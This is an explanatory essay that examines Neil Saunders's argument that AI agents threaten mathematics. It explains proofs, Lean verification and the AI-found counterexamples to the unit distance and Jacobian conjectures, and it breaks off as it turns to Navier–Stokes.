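# Neil Saunders's argument that AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics

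## What the article says, and what a reader needs to know first

*AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics* is a short article by Neil Saunders, a mathematician at City St George's, University of London. The science site Mapping Ignorance ran it on 1 December 2026. Saunders argues that mathematics itself is at risk because artificial intelligence (AI) systems have settled a run of questions that people had failed to settle for decades. By late November, these included the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous problem in mathematics.

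Research mathematicians work on questions that have no known answer. When they find an answer, they write out a proof, other specialists check it, and a journal publishes it. Jobs, grants and prizes go largely to the people who find an answer first, but anyone can build on the result. "The whole field of mathematics" could therefore mean two things, which AI could affect quite differently. It could mean the profession, which is the jobs, training, credit and funding that support research mathematicians, or the discipline, which is the shared body of mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever produces it. A machine that answered every question on a list of unsolved problems would give the discipline more theorems but leave the profession with less to do.

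### The author and the two headlines

Saunders works on representation theory, the study of abstract symmetry. According to his profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, he earned his doctorate in pure mathematics at the University of Sydney, held research posts in Bristol, Lausanne and London, and taught at the University of Greenwich from 2017 until he became a senior lecturer at City in 2024. He has also published on mathematics education, and the profile lists AI and the philosophy of mind among his interests. He is a mathematician and does not build AI systems, so his account of what mathematicians fear has more authority than anything he might say about how the systems work.

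Saunders's article first appeared in The Conversation's UK edition. His university announced it on 23 November under the headline *AI has solved a host of big maths problems* (2026), which continues "here's why this threatens the whole field of mathematics". The article mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) dates the posting of that proof to 20 November. So Saunders finished the article within three days of the largest result it mentions, before mathematicians had much time to absorb it.

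The two headlines end in nearly the same words but give different sources for the threat. In The Conversation's version, the threat comes from big problems having already been solved, and the reader can expect reasons. Mapping Ignorance made "AI agents" the source and dropped the solved problems and the promise of reasons. Editors usually write headlines, so the flat claim that the whole field is under threat may be stronger than anything Saunders would have chosen. He is more careful in at least one place, where he describes the papers that OpenAI released in October as "claiming" solutions to problems, while The Conversation's headline describes them as solved.

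### Problems, conjectures and proofs

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but that nobody has proved or refuted. Whether an unsettled conjecture is true is always an open problem, but some open problems have no proposed answer. A conjecture often keeps its name after it is settled. Mathematicians still speak of the Jacobian conjecture, one of the cases Saunders cites, although they have known since July 2026 that it is false.

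A proof leads from accepted starting points to the statement in question by steps that each follow logically from earlier ones. Trying many cases does not amount to a proof. An old example is the formula n × n + n + 41, where n is a whole number. Starting from n = 0, it gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves. The results stay prime up to n = 39, and someone who had tried those forty cases might well conjecture that the formula always gives a prime. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41 and therefore not prime.

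The number 40 is a counterexample, a single object that refutes a general statement. Proving such a statement takes an argument that covers every case, but other people can often check a counterexample quickly, even if finding it took decades. The Jacobian result was a counterexample too. It came out on a Sunday afternoon in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning.

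Long proofs are harder to check. Mathematicians accept a proof once others have checked it and found no errors, but they sometimes miss some. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes the best-known case. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers that had gone unproved for about 350 years. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair. AI makes errors harder to catch because a language model's bad proof lacks the visible signs of poor work that usually warn readers about a weak mathematician's. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science that AI "has broken that signal".

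### Proof assistants, Lean and agents

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, a notation as strict as a programming language. Rewriting a statement and its proof in that notation is called formalisation. Lean is the proof assistant behind most of the AI results that matter here. The refutation above takes four lines in it:

```lean
theorem formula_fails :
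    ∃ n a b : Nat,
      a > 1 ∧ b > 1 ∧ n * n + n + 41 = a * b :=
  ⟨40, 41, 41, by decide, by decide, by decide⟩
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and", so the statement says that there are whole numbers n, a and b, with a and b both greater than 1, for which n × n + n + 41 equals a × b. This means the formula n × n + n + 41 sometimes gives a number that is not prime. The last line is the proof. It supplies 40, 41 and 41 for n, a and b, then has Lean check three conditions: that a is greater than 1, that b is greater than 1, and that both sides of the equation equal 1,681. If the 40 were changed to 39, Lean would reject the file, because the left side would equal 1,601.

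Lean breaks longer proofs into elementary steps in the same way, and a small core program checks them one at a time. A reader who trusts that core does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, person or machine. Earlier computer-assisted proofs required more trust. When mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, they split the problem into thousands of cases and wrote programs to check them, so the proof's reliability depended on those programs. According to Live Science, confidence grew slowly, helped by a simpler proof in 1997 and a machine-checked one in 2005.

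Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Without the conditions a > 1 and b > 1, the theorem in the example would be worthless, because n = 0, a = 1 and b = 41 would satisfy it, and the fact that 41 = 1 × 41 has no bearing on whether the formula gives primes. Lean would accept this version too. Somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, even if nobody reads the proof.

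The last term, "AI agent", appears in Mapping Ignorance's headline. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, try, check and retry without a person at each step. In mathematics, the model might receive a problem, sketch a plan, and write part of a proof, or a program that searches for a counterexample. It then runs the result through a tool such as Lean. If the tool returns an error at a particular line, the model uses the error to revise its attempt and runs it again, until the check succeeds or the computing budget runs out.

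Some systems don't use Lean. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* separates formal systems, which write proofs for a computer to check, from informal ones, which write ordinary mathematical prose for human experts to check. It says the strongest systems of both kinds are typically agents.

### What Saunders thought a year earlier

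In 2025 Saunders doubted that any of this would produce trustworthy proofs. He gave his view in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. The article refers to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, as "this year's tournament", so it dates from the second half of that year. He reasoned that developers train an AI model to find the most probable answer, which may not be the right one. Every step in a proof has to be correct, not just reasonable. "You wouldn't want to use it in writing a proof," he said, any more than you would want ChatGPT to write your life insurance contract.

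This was a fair account of how language models begin their training, though by 2025 developers were also rewarding models for answers that proved correct. The comparison with insurance fails because software can check a formal proof but can't certify that a contract covers what the buyer thinks it covers. A mistake in a contract may therefore stay hidden until somebody makes a claim. Suppose a model produces a valid proof once in a thousand attempts and Lean rejects the other 999. The model is hopelessly unreliable by Saunders's measure, and the failed attempts use computing time, but every proof that Lean accepts is a correct proof of the formal statement. Tao made the same point to Live Science, saying that forcing AI to write in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs.

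Buzzard shared Saunders's caution. In the same 2025 article, he said no AI system had ever told mathematicians something interesting that they did not already know. But in July 2026, he told Fortune "It is a big day" on the morning after the Jacobian result.

Saunders's change of position matters for his argument. As long as machines' proofs were unreliable, mathematicians were clearly needed to make sure that results were true. The 2026 article opens without that reassurance. It presents the machines' results as established fact, and Saunders is now alarmed because the machines are getting things right.

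### The argument in steps

The steps below reconstruct the opening of the article, up to the point where Saunders turns to how the companies did it.

1. During 2026 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic made "stunning progress" on hundreds of open problems, many of them decades old.
2. Some of these were among the most important problems in mathematics. Two were Millennium Prize problems, from the list of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.
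3. The results now come in bulk. One release contained over 700 papers on 372 open problems, and its sheer scale is what shocked mathematicians.
4. A release on that scale can destroy a whole area of research for the people who work in it. This is the threat to the profession.
5. The same thing could "dismantle" mathematics as such. This is the threat to the discipline.
6. Therefore AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics.

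Saunders supports the first three steps by naming the results and linking to the announcements. For the fourth and fifth, he relies only on the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said the October release had "annihilated" his field of research. The conclusion comes from the headline. The evidence is therefore strongest on what the machines did and weakest on how that will affect mathematics, which is the part a doubter would dispute.

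The fourth premise follows from the third only if research mathematicians depend on having problems they can solve before a machine does, an assumption Saunders does not spell out. It is plausible as a description of how careers currently work. It may be less true of people who mainly teach, or who build theories and choose which questions deserve attention, and it could become less true for everyone if universities began to reward other things.

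Going from the fourth to the fifth is harder. If AI has finished off an area of research, it has done so by answering that area's questions, and the discipline now has the answers. Taken alone, the fact that hurts the profession is a gain for the discipline. Seeing it as a loss requires a further claim about what mathematics is for. Perhaps the discipline consists of human understanding, and proofs that nobody follows add little to it. Perhaps it needs a steady supply of trained people to survive, and they will stop coming once the careers go. Both are serious possibilities, but a list of solved problems does not establish either of them.

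Tao had already argued the opposite in the 2025 Live Science article. He expected AI to sweep through the literature within a few years, trying thousands of conjectures at a time and settling some high-profile ones, which is roughly what happened within about a year. But he did not expect it to end mathematics. He pointed out that computers had taken over entire areas of the field before, and that "computer" was once the name of a human job. "It didn't mean mathematics died," he said, because people moved on to harder problems when that job disappeared.

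History supports Tao's argument, but the argument assumes that mathematicians will have harder problems to move on to and that people will have some advantage in solving them. In 2025 he thought that standard techniques probably couldn't solve the highest-profile problems, and that AI would solve the easier ones first. Saunders's second premise bears directly on this. If a model can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is no longer clear which harder problems only people can solve. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, was less sure than Tao even then. He told Live Science that the long-term outcome depended on how well mathematicians adapt.

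### Dates and credits

Most of the article's facts are accurate. Saunders dates OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement to September, and Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* gives the date as 8 September. His figure of "over 700" papers is a fair rounding of the 722 that The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counted in the October release. His claim that some of the problems had baffled people for "centuries" is slightly exaggerated, since the oldest one he names, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859.

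Saunders is less precise about dates. He says a steady stream of results began in April 2026 and "started with" the unit distance conjecture, a geometry question posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the Jacobian conjecture. But OpenAI announced the unit distance result on 20 May, and the Jacobian result followed in July. Plus Maths dates the turmoil from around the middle of May.

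Saunders may have been thinking of a different Erdős problem, about 60 years old, which Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve in late April. If so, Saunders has the right month but the wrong problem. *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, by the science writer Ananyo Bhattacharya, reported that experts thought the method was new. Tao told Nature that the solution implicitly linked numbers and probability. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had generally been unimpressed by AI's results until then, called this one "reasonably interesting".

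AI's successes also did not begin with either of them. The unit distance problem was the most significant Erdős problem that AI had solved, but not the first, as Asia Times noted. Fortune traces the acceleration to mid-2025, when AI models first solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) came out on 13 April, before any of the results that Saunders lists. In it, Tao described AI as good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

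That warning matters more to the argument than the month does. A count of solved problems leaves out the problems the models tried and failed to solve. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the models are about to solve the rest of an area's problems or have only solved the easiest ones. The warning has less force against individual results, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still a proof however many failures preceded it.

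The other slip is in how Saunders assigns credit. He writes of "a breakthrough by OpenAI on" the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which a reader could easily take to mean that OpenAI was responsible for both, when it was responsible only for the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced the Jacobian result on 19 July. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* records that he found it with Anthropic's model Fable 5, a version of Claude that had gone on general release only a few weeks earlier. If anything, the correction helps Saunders's case. Two competing companies had settled decades-old conjectures within about two months of each other, so the ability did not depend on one firm's methods, and one firm's decision to stop would not have removed it.

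## Two refuted conjectures: unit distances and the Jacobian

In both the OpenAI result of May 2026 and the Anthropic result of July, a model produced a counterexample to a well-known conjecture, and mathematicians quickly confirmed it. These are the oldest of the big results in Saunders's article, and people have had months to work with them, so they are a reasonable test of his claim that machines damage a field by solving its problems.

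### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians write u(n) for the largest possible number of such pairs. For example, the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 make 7 points. The sides give 6 pairs and the segments from the centre to the corners give another 6, so u(7) is at least 12.

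The hard part is determining how fast u(n) grows. OpenAI (2026) gave two easy cases when it announced its result: n points in a row have n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid has about 2n. Erdős got more out of the square grid by choosing a different distance. Since 5 = 1² + 2², a point in the grid has eight others at distance √5, each one step away in one direction and two in the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns those distances into 1, so every point not near the edge has 8 neighbours, which makes about 4n pairs. The distance √65 gives 16 neighbours, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and √1105 gives 32. Here 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and these primes all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime of that kind doubles the number of neighbours.

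But the grid has to be wide enough to contain such long distances, so the gain comes slowly. Erdős's method yields n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. Since log log n grows with n, the exponent falls towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, or formally, that u(n) is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Refuting this required finding ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for one fixed δ greater than zero.

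Erdős also proved an upper limit of about n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to n^(4/3) in 1984, and no one has improved that exponent since.

### How the construction beats the grid

The counterexample came from an internal, general-purpose OpenAI model. According to Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof. OpenAI then showed the proof to outside mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their version goes roughly as follows.

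Each point (a, b) of the plane corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős's grid then consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers. Adding a complex number of size 1, such as 3/5 + (4/5)i, moves any point by a step of length 1. The step 3/5 + (4/5)i comes from the prime 5, which factors in the Gaussian integers as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives this step. A set of points has many unit distances if many steps of length 1 lead from one of its points to another.

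Erdős used more and more primes within one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It used number fields, which are formed by adding roots of a polynomial to the fractions and allowing all sums, products and quotients. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. A complex number a + bi with fractional a and b takes two, so the Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. Combinatorial geometers don't usually need much algebraic number theory, which is the study of such fields.

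In a field of degree 2f, of the kind the model used, each number has f different images in the complex plane. Together, these images turn the field's integers into a regular lattice in 2f dimensions. In these fields, a number that has size 1 in one image has size 1 in all of them, so a step of size 1 is short in every direction. From most lattice points inside a box, such a step leads to another point in the box or just outside it. Keeping only one of the f images projects the lattice onto the plane. No two points land in the same place, and the steps still have length 1.

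The gain comes from counting. Suppose the box holds 1,000^f points and, after allowing for losses at the edges, each point has 2^f neighbours. Then n = 1,000^f, and 2^f is about n^0.1. The number of pairs is therefore about n^1.1, and this remains true however large f becomes. A constant gain in each dimension turns into a fixed power of n, which is exactly what Erdős had thought impossible. (The real figures are far less generous.)

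The remaining task is to find that many steps. In a suitable field, a prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, whereas 5 split into only one pair earlier. There are 2^f ways to choose one factor from each pair, and using powers of the factors gives more combinations. In larger fields, however, the factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to actual numbers. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, so if there are far more combinations than classes, many combinations must share a class. Any two that share a class can be combined into an actual number of size 1.

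So the construction needs fields of ever higher degree in which the number of classes does not grow too fast and a fixed prime splits completely in every field. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of such fields. Alon and colleagues give an example based on the primes from 3 to 17, with 101 as the prime that splits. The model's own paper, OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, used a different kind of tower and several splitting primes. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that one prime was enough.

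Any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture. The model gave no value for δ, and the nine mathematicians got about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, Sawin raised it to 0.014 by sharpening every step of the argument. Even with his exponent, n has to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹ before the average number of neighbours doubles. The best possible exponent is now known to lie between 1.014 and 4/3.

Sawin also explained why people had missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix another number field and take larger and larger boxes in it. He found that every field then gives the same bound as Erdős's, with no hint that a more complicated field would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who received a Fields Medal in July, had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree increase, but called it "a very scary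 dynamic" that often fails.

### The sum-product conjecture falls a week later

Four mathematicians almost immediately used the idea that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture to refute another of his conjectures. Saunders's argument implies instead that solving a famous problem should leave its specialists with less to do.

The sum-product conjecture concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers from a finite set A. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Sets of evenly spaced numbers have few sums, and sets of numbers in a constant ratio have few products. The conjecture is that no large set has few of both, and that if A has m members, either the sums or the products must number almost m². Erdős made the conjecture in 1976 in four versions, for natural numbers, integers, real numbers and complex numbers,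 according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets of m real numbers with at most m^(2 − c) sums and at most m^(2 − c) products, for a fixed c above zero. They started from an old example that multiplies a run of evenly spaced numbers by a short run of numbers in constant ratio. In one dimension, this saves only a logarithmic factor, which is too little to refute the conjecture. They moved the example into number fields of growing degree d, replacing the evenly spaced numbers with a box of lattice points and the numbers in constant ratio with units. A unit is an algebraic integer whose reciprocal is also an algebraic integer, such as 1 + √2, whose reciprocal is √2 − 1. The number of products is then smaller than m² by a factor of at least 2 for each dimension, or 2^d in total.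 Since m grows exponentially with d, this saving is a fixed power of m, like the gain in neighbours in the unit distance construction.

The four said OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to return to the problem using fields of large degree. Early on, they tried out ideas on GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested one lemma that replaced a harder published result with a short argument. Otherwise, they wrote, the proof and its main ideas were almost entirely their own. The proof needed much less number theory than the unit distance result.

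The growing degree was the part that carried over. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that sets of this type obey the conjecture if the field stays the same. The version for whole numbers, which Erdős cared about most, is therefore still open. Sawin also found serious obstacles to using the technique on two close relatives of the unit distance problem, one about the number of different distances in the plane and the other about unit distances in three dimensions.

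It is hard to know how long people would have been the only ones pursuing the follow-up. *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over R*, a paper on Anthropic's website, refutes the same conjecture with much the same ingredients. It is undated and lists no human or AI author.

### Why Erdős's problems suited AI

Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, most of them short, precise and easy to understand without much theory. The public website erdosproblems.com tracks them. They are close to ideal for a company that wants to test a model, because the list is ready-made, each problem has a definite answer, and experts will notice if the model finds one. OpenAI was testing its model on a collection of these problems when the model solved this one.

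Some of the problems are easy, and nobody had tried hard to solve them, but the unit distance problem was not one of these. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later $500. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, grew tired of hearing that AI's first successes proved all the problems trivial, so on 16 April he published a list of the ten best. The list included the unit distance problem, which was solved about a month later.

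In the reflections that Alon and colleagues attached to their proof, Bloom wrote that a human discoverer would have had to be a good mathematician who spent a lot of time on the problem, tried seriously to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, expected other number fields to be worth trying, and knew class field theory well enough to finish the job. Few people would meet all four conditions. A model that has read most of the literature and can spend a week on an approach that may fail meets them easily. Arul Shankar, who read the model's working, noted that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and tried ideas from many areas before settling on the right one.

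Daniel Litt concluded that if problems like this stay open because specialists share a wrong belief or don't know a neighbouring area, then specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding good results. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same group of experts could have found the counterexample about as quickly if someone had asked them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to ask. Like Tao, she warned about the failures that go unreported.

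Other systems have since reached the result, which suggests that the problem suited language models in general. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that reached the same central idea in a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic employees said that their model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem, often by another route. Both attempts came after OpenAI's announcement, so whoever chose the problem already knew that a counterexample existed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, would count that as a real hint. He had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

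### The Jacobian conjecture

The July result concerns polynomial maps. Such a map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, computing each entry with a polynomial. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) sends (3, 2) to (7, 2). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first reverses the map and takes (7, 2) back to (3, 2). The inverse map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), is also polynomial.

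The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches space around each point. It is the determinant of a square table showing the rate at which each output changes with each input. For the map above, the first row of the table is 1, 2y and the second is 0, 1, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point.

The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that never equals zero has to be constant, so the conjecture amounted to the claim that a polynomial map which is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole.

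Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable case of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of variables in 1939. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Melissa Lee recounted in Monash Lens that several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, announced proofs that all turned out to contain subtle errors. She also explained that a counterexample had always seemed close because it is easy to write down a map that merges two points, or one with a constant determinant, and a counterexample only needs both properties.

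### Checking the counterexample by hand

Alpöge's map has three variables and fits in a social media post. It sends (x, y, z) to (p, q, w), where

```
p = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains x or y vanishes, which leaves p = −1/4, q = 0 and w = 0. Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

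```
p = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0
```

Two different points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can reverse this one. (A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), goes there too.)

The determinant looks much worse, since multiplying out the nine rates of change produces dozens of terms. A change of variables makes it manageable. Wherever x is not zero, put s = 1/x and r = y + 1/x. The formulas for p and q then shrink to

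```
p = r² + rs − wr³
q = 4r + 2s − 3wr²
```

One can now go from (x, y, z) to (p, q, w) in two stages, by way of (r, s, w), and multiply the determinants of the stages. The first stage has determinant −x. The second leaves w alone, so only the rates of p and q with respect to r and s matter, and its determinant is

```
(2r + s − 3wr²) × 2 − r × (4 − 6wr) = 2s = 2/x
```

The product of −x and 2/x is −2, so the full determinant is −2 wherever x is not zero. Because the determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z, it must also equal −2 where x is zero. The map therefore meets the conjecture's condition but violates its conclusion.

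The short formulas also show why the map merges points. Eliminating s from them gives wr³ − 2r² + qr − 2p = 0. For given p, q and w, this is a cubic in r, which normally has three solutions. Each solution gives a different starting point, so a typical output has three inputs.

A patient student can follow this example in an afternoon, although Fortune wrote of AI "reaching places where the human mind can’t follow". Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They dated their verification 20 July, the day after Alpöge's announcement, and others had posted Lean versions the same day. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in four or more variables. The conjecture is true in one variable and still open in two, Kraus's original case.

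### A reusable idea or only an answer

Mathematicians disagreed about how much the Jacobian result mattered. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called it "a pretty big deal". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said that it "tells us essentially nothing", as The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reported. In his view, it showed only that there are a lot of polynomials and that machines can check more of them than people can. He asked whether anyone would care if Moses came down the mountain with a tablet reading "Cancer can be cured", a comparison repeated in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. His point was that people want to learn something from the answer. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, had a milder form of the same complaint. He could check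 that the map worked, but he wanted to be able to "tell a story" about it.

Blumberg's account of how the machine succeeded is probably wrong. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao concluded that brute force was very unlikely to find a map like this. Its determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic error), and all of them must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. It is less clear how the model did find the map, because as Lee noted in July, nobody had yet published how Alpöge prompted it or what its output looked like.

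Two days after the announcement, Tao published a post that gave Mathew the story he was waiting for. It traces the map back to school algebra. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic one. If the cubic changes very slightly, one can still tell which root belongs to which factor and recover both factors, as long as the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic. Multiplying the factors together is therefore reversible near every point but three-to-one overall. To complete the construction, one needs a slice of this picture that matches ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found one, though he admitted that he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

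A. Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July, and David Speyer had a geometric explanation by 23 July. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes the mechanism as sweeping out the tangent lines of a curve. With a circle, for example, the map's input is a tangent line and a position along it, and its output is the point at that position. Each point outside the circle lies on two tangents, so two inputs give the same output. Other curves allow three or more. The paper extends the mechanism to every dimension above two and shows that a typical output can have arbitrarily many inputs. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (Huq-Kuruvilla, 2026) adapts the original map to arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the original fails because its determinant of −2 becomes zero. In September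 van den Essen (2026), who had written a book on the subject in 2000, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

So the July result did contain a reusable idea, but people had to extract it. In May the idea came with the proof, and the argument was over how original it was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Shankar, who has no stake in the company, was more generous and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Bloom's view was in between. He thought the result had taught mathematicians that number theory was much more relevant to discrete geometry than they had suspected. But it brought no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would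 probably have required.

Several of the experts who examined the unit distance result made that last point, and Blumberg said much the same about the Jacobian. It is a little unfair as a complaint about what mathematics gained, because both conjectures were false and nobody could have supplied the richer proof. It makes more sense as a comment on the machines' abilities so far, which is how Gowers used it. When he first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof.

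To justify his relief, Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the Gaussian integers, and to let the degree grow while the primes stay small. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for the related problem of distinct distances would need much longer hints. By this measure, AI was solving problems that needed only short hints, and the supply of those may be limited. But Gowers did not expect AI to stop there. He bet that it would soon produce solutions that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked, and within six months AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

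The two cases give Saunders mixed support. Both results left mathematicians with more work to do. Geometers gained a method, which four people then used to refute the sum-product conjecture. Algebraists have a new family of maps to classify, and the oldest case of the Jacobian conjecture is still open. The threat to the profession is easier to see in who got to do the follow-up work. Two of the four who refuted the sum-product conjecture, Bloom and Sawin, were among the nine people to whom OpenAI had shown the unit distance proof before it was public. A doctoral student who had spent two years on unit distances would have learned of the proof only when it became public on 20 May.

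## The Navier–Stokes problem and how teams of agents work

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem on 1 September 2026. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and the company put thousands of agents on them at once. By 5 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down.

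### The equations and the four permitted answers

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid that nothing can compress:

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f
∇ · u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and the left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Its first term is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and its second is the change from the parcel moving to where the flow is different. On the right, the pressure p pushes fluid from areas of high pressure to areas of low pressure, the viscosity ν evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels, and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The second line means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out of it.

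The difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, in which the velocity acts on itself. A much simpler equation, v′ = v² − v, shows the risk. Here v² drives growth and −v acts as friction. If v starts at 1/2, friction outweighs growth and the solution v = 1/(1 + e^t) decays towards zero. If v starts at 2, the solution is v = 2/(2 − e^t), which becomes infinite at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Mathematicians call this blowup, or a singularity. In a fluid it is much harder to tell whether growth will outweigh friction, because (u · ∇)u only moves momentum from place to place and adds no energy. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but he could not show that they stay smooth, meaning that they can be differentiated any number of times.

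Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem. It accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

- **A:** In infinite space with no external force, every smooth initial flow that dies away at large distances stays smooth for all time.
- **B:** The same is true in a periodic box, where fluid that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one.
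- **C:** In infinite space, some smooth initial flow and smooth external force have no smooth solution that lasts for all time with bounded energy.
- **D:** The same kind of breakdown can happen in a periodic box.

The notes to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explain that statements C and D allow an external force on the fluid, while A and B do not. C is therefore not the negation of A, and a proof of C answers the Clay Institute's question but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an external force.

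### What OpenAI proved in September

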